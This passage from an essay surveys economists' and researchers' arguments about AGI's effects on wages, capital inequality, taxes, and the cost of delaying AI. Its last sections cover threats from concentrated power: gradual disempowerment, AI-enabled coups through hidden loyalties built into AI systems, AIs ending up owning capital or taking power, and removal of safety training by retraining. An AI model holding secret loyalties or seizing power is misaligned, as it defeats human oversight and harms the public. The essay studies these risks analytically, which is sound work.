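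The last column shows that a small tax or ownership stake would be enough to share the gains. With 10,000 units of compute, a 10 percent tax on income from compute would raise ten times the entire wage bill. If workers together owned 1 percent of the compute, they would earn as much from it as from their jobs. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing what it earns. Without a policy of this kind, the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

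### Whether workers gain from the change

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If the economy is already efficient, this move can't raise total output, so they must have been producing at least that much outside the zone. Since workers earn what they produce, their wages after AGI must be at least as high as their old wages.

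This covers only the total, so some workers can lose heavily. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only when they can afford to, and pay changes gradually. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, firms automate a job as soon as a program can do it. When machines learn the last task that only a certain profession could do, that profession's pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces it. The best-paid specialists may take the largest pay cuts, because their pay reflected how rare they were.

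The comparison also starts from an economy in which compute does no work, unlike today's. In *Discussion*, the official comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they add to output, whereas Restrepo's model assumes workers are paid the full amount.

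The biggest gap in the proof is that a zone without AGI would need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes this, but replies that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people collectively, but some people, such as tenants, own no land.

Epoch AI's essay bases its pessimism on this point. It uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each with an exponent for its importance. Suppose the exponent on land is 0.1. If machine workers and their equipment multiply both labour and capital a thousandfold, while land and technology stay fixed, wages fall by half (1,000 to the power of −0.1 is about 0.5). Doubling productivity would make up for that. In the essay's forecast, innovation more than offsets the effect on wages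 for some time, then slows as it nears physical limits. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

Restrepo and Epoch AI therefore reach opposite conclusions about wages mainly because Epoch AI's model includes a resource that investment can't expand. Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, were unsure when they discussed Restrepo's paper on the Substack empiricrafting. Benzell put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today at 70 percent before the discussion and 71 percent after. Fradkin declined to take a side.

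### Trammell and Patel on who owns the machines

Restrepo divides income between work and compute but doesn't examine who owns the compute. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up that question in *Capital in the 22nd Century* in December 2025. They revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have been complements, so each made the other more valuable. If there are already more hammers than workers to use them, for example, an extra hammer is nearly useless but an extra worker is very valuable. So as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports them, finding that firms in the American economy can't easily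 replace workers with capital.

AI could turn capital into a substitute for labour. If robots can run a factory without workers, adding more robots doesn't make each one less useful. Saving by the rich would then no longer limit inequality by lowering returns on capital and raising wages.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The Gini is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini for incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The figure could be higher than 0.75 because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which are of little use to an AI economy. Company shares have a Gini well over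 0.9, and ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. As an illustration rather than an estimate, Trammell and Patel suggest that inequality might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and would keep rising if the rich saved at higher rates and earned higher returns.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing machines and methods that made underused workers more productive. Once machines can run without workers, a large workforce attracts no investment, and each country's relative income depends on the capital it started with. Natural resources wouldn't help much, because they earn only about 5 percent of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Amodei dreams of nearly the opposite, 20 percent growth in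 the developing world. Both views could be partly right, since a country can fall further behind while its people get cheaper goods and better medicine.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

### Whether the gap matters if everyone is rich

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could supply everyone with everything. He thinks Trammell and Patel are worried mostly about envy, since people judge their lives by comparison. TheZvi, who has little faith in Trammell and Patel's scenario, partly shares Thompson's attitude and, in *Dos Capital*, would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times more wealth, even if other people owned galaxies.

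TheZvi also explains why abundance isn't enough. When the investor Garry Tan answered Trammell and Patel by saying that open markets work far better than redistribution, TheZvi replied that if labour income falls to zero, anyone without capital "starves anyway", even if prices fall and quality rises. The same objection applies to Thompson's question, because robots that could feed everyone will feed only those with some claim on them. How urgent this is again depends on land and energy. In Restrepo's model, workers keep at least their old total income and fall behind only in relative terms. If wages fall below subsistence, many workers need a transfer to stay alive.

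As the table shows, a small transfer would keep everyone comfortable. But it would leave the owners with nearly all the wealth, and TheZvi agrees that enough wealth soon becomes power.

### Whether people will pay extra for people

All these forecasts assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine made what they buy, but Ben Thompson thinks they care a great deal. He expects podcasts, art and courtship to keep their value because a human is involved, and he believes that plentiful AI art will make human art more desirable. He argues that if envy survives in a world of abundance, people's desire for one another will too, and that this desire will create jobs.

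The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind, has some evidence for this. In June 2026 he told Patel about an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if they thought a person had made it. With 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI-made print didn't change. Buyers seem to pay for a connection with a particular artist, which may be hard to sell on a large scale. Imas expects ordinary jobs to matter more than art. A doctor would still have a job if machines did everything except tell patients the diagnosis and comfort them, and patients paid more to have a human do that part.

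The effect on wages could be large. Suppose that in the last row of the table all workers moved into services that only humans can provide, and that people spent a fifth of their income on those services. With machines producing 10,000 units, wages would total 2,500 units instead of 100. Wages would rise with machine output, and the labour share would stay at 20 percent. This result depends on people continuing to spend the same share of their income on human services as they get richer.

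Trammell doubts that people will spend most of their money on human work once machines make today's goods cheap. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict how people would live once machines made everything cheap. This person might expect everyone to have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects machines to keep creating new goods that people want, though he admits that spending could shift toward human work instead. Imas points out that economists lack the data to say, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in most kinds of work.

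Restrepo also objects that different cultures admire different things. He jokes in his slides that the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. Even if everyone valued some form of art without limit, only a select few would earn rising wages from it. The discussants agree that compute can't replace an athlete, because spectators pay to see human struggle. They add that the economy can grow without replacing athletes, as long as machines can do enough of the other work. Human-made goods may well keep many people in jobs, but the case that they will keep the *average* worker's pay rising with the economy is much weaker.

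### Whether capital can grow without limit

The labour share reaches zero only if capital never stops growing. If compute stayed at 1,000 units in the table, workers would permanently keep 9 percent of income. Restrepo assumes unlimited growth, and his discussants question that assumption. By their figures, microprocessor performance per dollar improved 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that humans would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks machines could already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

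Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the same assumption using supply and demand. People save only if the return covers the value their machines lose and also rewards them for waiting, say with 3 percent a year. Fast progress makes machines lose value quickly, since next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If that loss is 30 percent a year, a new machine must earn 33 percent a year to be worth building. Capital can grow forever only if the next machine still earns that much, no matter how many already exist. Albrecht thinks it more plausible that capital would stop growing at some point, with owners receiving perhaps 60 or 70 percent of income and workers the rest.

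He describes a second route to a zero labour share, in which capital and labour are perfectly interchangeable and human work becomes worthless. But in Restrepo's model, workers and machines are interchangeable at a fixed rate, and a worker still earns the price of the compute that would replace him or her. Labour's share vanishes only because compute keeps growing, so both routes depend on that assumption.

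The recent rental price of one AI chip suggests that machines may hold their value better than Albrecht fears. Patel noted in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier, although much better chips were available. Smarter models had made the same chip more useful. But the price increase may reflect a temporary shortage. According to Trammell, for most of the history of computing, people ran out of valuable uses for computation so quickly that its value halved every 18 months.

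### Who really pays a tax on capital

Albrecht's main objection is that a tax on capital would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, they will pay only for machines that earn at least 10 percent, so nobody builds those that would have earned between 5 and 10. With fewer machines, each worker produces less and earns less, while the savers still get their 5 percent. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people can escape it by spending their money instead of saving it. Albrecht adds that the tax shrinks the stock of capital more when it is easier to replace workers with machines.

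TheZvi answers that a government can obviously help workers by giving them the tax revenue. In Albrecht's model, workers still lose in the long run, even with that money, because the tax shrinks the economy while savers end up with the same return as before.

But the result depends on savers earning only the minimum they will accept. In the world that Trammell and Patel describe, capital grows forever because it always earns more than that, so there is a surplus to tax. Wages in Restrepo's model don't depend on the number of machines either. Suppose a 10 percent tax discouraged so much investment that compute reached only 1,000 units instead of 10,000. Workers would have 100 units in wages and 100 from the tax, twice what they would get without it, even though total output would be about nine-tenths lower. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong during the transition, when production still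 requires both workers and machines, and weak once automation is complete. A tax designed for full automation could do real harm if a government introduced it too early.

Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but they worry more that capital would move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. The holdings there would take most of a decade to double if capital earns 5 percent a year, but less than a year if it earns 100 percent. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. A country that refused to join a global tax might attract enough capital to outgrow all the others, which could then no longer pressure it to join.

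A tax on consumption would avoid some of these problems. The economist Tom Holden proposed one because what people consume matters more for their lives than what they own. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would let ownership become more and more concentrated. TheZvi objects that it would also miss any wealth AI systems held, because they don't consume in the usual sense.

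A tax on land and other natural resources can't drive them abroad or reduce their supply. Trammell and Patel consider it inadequate because these resources earn only about 5 percent of income. But 5 percent of output in the last row of the table is about 505 units, five times the wage bill. Such a tax would do little to narrow the gap, but it would raise more than enough to make every worker much better off. The case for taxing capital itself is strongest if the goal is to spread ownership and the power that comes with it, as well as income.

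### Whether property rights would survive

Trammell and Patel predict that the heirs of today's rich will own nearly everything, which requires courts and governments to respect today's property rights for generations. Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more likely that people would lose control of it, and expects ideas about property to change considerably if they keep control. TheZvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim over superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

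Even if the law held, people might not remain the owners. An economy run by AIs would work badly if the AIs couldn't own anything or sign contracts. If they could, TheZvi argues, AIs would be the best investors and would end up with the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay added that rapid change creates new forms of wealth, which AIs would understand before people did. Today's billionaires would then lose their share along with everyone else, and inequality among humans would matter little.

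Some people want to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in upholding the law. TheZvi isn't reassured, because AIs could respect one another's property while taking that of humans. Groups with great wealth but little power have often had their property taken. People could also overturn property rights. A reader of TheZvi's post argued that these rights have never lasted long once large parts of a population felt they had no stake in the existing order, so extreme inequality could destroy the laws that protect it.

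Redistribution depends on the law as much as private fortunes do. A government can tax compute only if it can identify the owners and make them pay, and a citizen's share of the revenue is a legal claim on what the machines produce.

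## Models of the cost of waiting

A government can share out the money from AI years after it is made, but nobody can compensate a person who died before a cure arrived. Accelerationists conclude that caution causes deaths. Andreessen wrote, in a passage that Fortune quoted, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune's reviewer asked about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen's accusation applies to those deaths too, because someone who launches a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everybody imposes 82 million expected deaths on people who mostly never agreed to the risk.

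Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, would accept a one-year delay in AI if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because "nearly a billion people" whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in the meantime. That figure is too high, since the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) add up to about 685 million deaths from all causes between 2026 and 2035. But cutting the risk of extinction by one point would save only 82 million people in expectation, one percent of the world's population, so his refusal still follows if AI would have saved most of the 685 million.

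### The break-even calculation

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or 0.77 percent of a population of about 8.2 billion. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.77 percentage points to break even, counting only people alive now.

The exact threshold is a little lower, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the AI catastrophe anyway. If p₀ is the risk of launching now, p₁ the risk a year later and d the yearly death rate, both choices save equally many people when

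p₀ − p₁ = d × (1 − p₁)

If launching now carries a 10 percent risk, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by 0.70 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is 95 percent, a reduction of 0.04 points is enough, because people who will probably die at the launch lose little by postponing it.

If AI could prevent only half of deaths, the threshold would halve to about 0.38 points. Even that figure makes delay look worse than it is, because it counts every death equally. If AI saved an 80-year-old from a heart attack but not from ageing, that person might gain ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the threshold is closer to 0.1 points.

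The threshold changes little if the cures come late. If AI needs ten years of clinical trials to produce them, delaying AI by a year still moves them from, say, 2036 to 2037, and the people who die in between miss them. The threshold rises slightly, to 0.84 points, because the world's population is ageing. It falls if some of the medical work would go ahead without AI. If delaying AI by a year set the cures back by only three months, the threshold would be about 0.2 points. If AI never produced any cures, any reduction in risk would justify the wait, counting only lives.

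### Counting future generations

All these thresholds leave out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom included them in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which assumes that our descendants could settle other galaxies and that a future life counts as much as a present one. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people. Because galaxies last for billions of years, each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives but only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On that basis, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion.

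Barnett replies that this reasoning applies to asteroids but not to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own and might settle the galaxies. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but we would have to weigh it against the billions AI might save. He adds that any AI that could wipe out humanity could also cure ageing.

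Like the case for machine successors, this depends on whether the machines would be conscious and what they would want. Barnett thinks doubts about their consciousness are confused. He also argues that even if the doubts are right, delay helps the distant future only if its effects last. He points out that nobody would start a war today for benefits a billion years away, because nobody can predict that far ahead.

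That is a reasonable default, though AI might be an exception if the first superintelligent systems fix their aims permanently. Bostrom's numbers are so large that even a one-in-a-million chance of a lasting effect would put the threshold at 0.1 points, still below the figure for people alive now. But an argument that holds under almost any amount of doubt could justify almost any sacrifice, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

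Even people who care about the future have reason not to wait forever, because wars or engineered diseases could end civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this accumulating risk against the one-off risk of launching AGI. Waiting is worthwhile only while another year reduces the launch risk by more than it adds in other risks. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher one.

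### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question and counts only people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

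(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching now with never launching, when launching later may be safer. It also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Bostrom accepts that people don't value years of life in this way, and says few would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double their remaining years. But his adjustment for this is mild, and by itself lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

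His main model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 20 percent.

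| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay if 2.5% of people die each year | Best delay if 0.77% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is finished after a short delay.

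Bostrom uses the 2.5 percent rate because a constant risk of that size gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual death rate is less than a third of that, because much of the world's population is young. The last column understates future deaths, because people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age. Allowing for that still gives a wait of nine or ten years in the 10 percent row, rather than eight months. The model's waits are therefore short partly because a simplification makes people die too early.

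In later versions of his model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. The best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before full use.

A very high initial risk that research reduces slowly but steadily would justify a much longer wait. So would a treatment for ageing that doesn't require superintelligence. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting ten does now. A longer wait would also be justified if years of life beyond about 70 added little, but he rejects that view because old age would no longer mean illness and loneliness.

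The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and cited Bostrom's paper as an example of it. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as vague support for going faster and ignore the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he does not consider counting only existing people a complete ethical view, but thinks it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated view implies.

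### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by weighing higher consumption, rather than better medicine, against the risk of extinction. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption (1 percent times six). The 10 percent gain is larger, so in this model they should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

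How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, meaning that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't start in either case.

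In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when AI is launched, and AI may also halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
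| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has a ceiling that rich people are already near. Medical benefits can outweigh a large risk, however, because they add years of life, which is also what people killed by AI would lose.

If AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. This again assumes that nobody would ever get the cures without the gamble on AI. If people could have them 30 years later at a much lower risk, most of the reason to gamble would disappear.

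Jones acknowledges that delay or safety research might lower the risk. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option to pause AI. In August 2025, he reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

### Estimates of the risk

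Published estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Barnett gives no number but thinks the risk is very low, because today's models mostly behave well and he sees no evidence that they are pretending. Jones wrote in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that many experts put the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

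These estimates are all judgements, since there is no record of past launches, and they cover different outcomes and periods. But they can be used to work out how much a year's delay would have to achieve. If the total risk is 0.3 percent, a full year's delay could not save enough of the people now alive to justify it, even if it removed the danger entirely. At 5 percent, the year would have to remove about a seventh of the risk, and at 10 percent about a fourteenth. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, almost any progress would be worth waiting for.

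Two people who agree that the risk is 10 percent can still disagree about waiting if one thinks a year of research would remove a fifth of that risk and the other thinks it would remove none. I find it harder to estimate how much research would reduce the risk than how large the risk is, and far fewer people have published estimates of the reduction.

Spending can also reduce AI risk without delaying AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

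### What the models leave out

The models mostly assume that waiting makes AI safer. Barnett doubts this because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, as people discovered faults and fixed them. This is good evidence about ordinary failures, which leave survivors who can learn from them, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could itself be dangerous. It might come so early that people lose patience before it would help, or it might push the work into secret military projects. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended.

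Slowing only the dangerous kinds of AI would avoid much of the loss from waiting, if it were possible. Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in medicine. Barnett thinks specialised medical systems won't be enough, because cures also need factories, equipment and supply chains. He argues that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced hospital scanners without an industry that could make liquid helium. He expects the largest gains from general-purpose AI workers, which are also the systems that worry people most.

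The calculations also assume that the cures reach everyone. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, since they have the least time and the least to lose, but he leaves out who would receive its benefits. If the treatments reached only a tenth of those who needed them, a year's delay would cause a tenth as many deaths, and the break-even threshold would fall from 0.77 points to about 0.08. The poor would still face the full risk of extinction. Accelerationists who appeal to the 63 million deaths a year therefore need a plan to deliver the cures as well as discover them.

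Finally, in these models one decision-maker controls the launch date. If one company waits and an equally careful rival launches on the original date, the wait neither causes nor prevents deaths, because the cures and the danger both arrive on time. If the rival is less careful, waiting makes things worse. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its head start for safety work, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and the AI Futures Project estimates that even Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A pause of several years would need rivals to agree to it or governments to impose it.

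## Arguments about power: who could check the owners of advanced AI

A government can tax compute or delay a launch only if it can make AI's owners obey, and citizens can get a share of the tax only if they can make the government pay. Several writers think both abilities depend on the people at the top needing everyone else, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

### The dependence argument

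1. Nobody rules or gets rich alone. Rulers need taxes, soldiers and officials, and owners need workers.
2. The people who supply these things can withhold them by striking, emigrating, dodging taxes or refusing to shoot.
3. Rulers and owners therefore make concessions, such as higher wages, schools, fair courts and votes.
4. AI and robots could supply the labour, the revenue and the armed force instead.
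5. Refusal would then cost the people at the top very little, and they would have less reason to keep making concessions.

The early steps of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. The paper adds the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. Automated forces wouldn't hesitate to fire on a crowd. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI already makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive.

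Pensioners don't fit this argument well. They do little paid work, can't strike and don't serve in armies, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. So political rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a ruler who wanted to ignore an election would need human officials and police to cooperate. No country has tried to uphold voting rights when hardly anyone's work is needed and machines do the policing.

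*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a reasonable test for these arguments. Concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how it would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Three groups of researchers have given different explanations.

### Drift, neglect and coups

Kulveit and colleagues describe how the public could lose power without anyone trying to take it. A company hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, a ministry automates its offices because machines are cheaper and don't take bribes, and a lonely person prefers an AI friend that is always patient. Each choice is sensible, but each removes a person who could have objected. People influence society deliberately when they vote or boycott, but the paper argues that most of their influence comes from society needing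 them to function. This influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

In this account, society fails to correct itself because problems in one part spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. A state that taxes AI and supports everyone with the proceeds no longer depends on its citizens' earnings, while they depend on its payments. This is a serious problem for the economists' proposals to tax capital or compute, which can restore people's income but not necessarily their power.

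*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism has some merit, since strikes, sabotage or a political crisis could interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect rising prosperity to hide people's loss of influence, and AI-equipped police to predict and stop unrest. But such police would come late in the process, and people have years of bargaining power before then, which they could use to secure protections.

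Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect states and companies to neglect ordinary people. They argue that these institutions invest in people because doing so brings economic returns and because people can threaten their hold on power. They compare AI to oil, which has let some governments prosper while their citizens stayed poor. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no economic reason to fund schools. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a large shift in revenue towards taxes on AI companies as a sign that the curse is beginning.

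*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of their argument, puts two worries ahead of inequality between people: society would have less reason to care about humans at all, and those already in power would become harder to displace. Talented outsiders can rise today because organisations need them, but organisations won't need them if they can rent the same talent from AI by the hour.

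Drago and Laine's argument is weaker for democracies, where politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to fund schools even if schooling brings in no revenue. They accept that votes matter and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but they worry that a country which taxed its AI companies to support its people would fall behind countries that didn't.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how people could deliberately seize power using AI. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A president or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that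 armies and ministries later adopt. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. The paper calls for AI that obeys the law rather than any individual, outside tests for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several bodies that can check one another.

These accounts call for different remedies. Testing military AI for secret loyalties might prevent a coup, but it wouldn't stop a tax office from replacing its staff to save money. Protecting those jobs would do little to stop a general with a loyal army of drones.

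### The problem with an obedient machine

Much safety research aims at alignment, which in its narrow technical sense means that an AI system tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that success would reduce the risk that an AGI takes power for itself, but increase the risk that whoever controls it uses it to take power. A misaligned AGI might take power because power is useful for almost any goal. A would-be dictator, however, needs an AI that follows orders, so research that makes AI controllable also makes it more useful to the dictator.

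The paper doesn't treat this tradeoff as unavoidable. A system could serve the interests of everyone it might affect, or it could follow its owner's instructions but refuse to help with a coup, as a conscript might. But today's methods can train a system to pursue almost any goal, and anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply undo its safety training. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that one of their methods makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

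An AI that reliably refuses bad orders creates a further problem. Many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, but anyone who can do that can also give it bad goals. If nobody can change its goals, a mistake in them may be permanent. Requiring several people to agree before the AI can be retrained would ease the problem but not remove it, since they might all agree on something terrible.

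Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, involves a similar conflict. It prevents a few companies from keeping the technology to themselves and lets independent researchers study it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put more hope in social measures that could reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release, and making companies liable for harm. These measures need a government that isn't itself seeking dictatorial power.

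### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

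Power centralization ranked fourth for expected severity at 3.47 out of 5, almost tied with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

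These numbers are less precise than they look. The study combined concentrated power and an unfair distribution of benefits into one category. Its definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy, which are hardly equivalent. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialise in AI risk and volunteer for such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as AI weapons, but its probability estimate of about 18 percent is unreliable.

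### Whether competition disperses power

Accelerationists reply that the best protection against a powerful AI is other AIs. If many companies sell similar systems, they argue, customers can leave any company that mistreats them, and no owner can impose its terms on everyone. A company or government that tried to seize power would face rivals with AI nearly as good. In a June 2023 essay arguing that AI will save the world, Andreessen called for large companies, start-ups and free open-source models all to compete without barriers.

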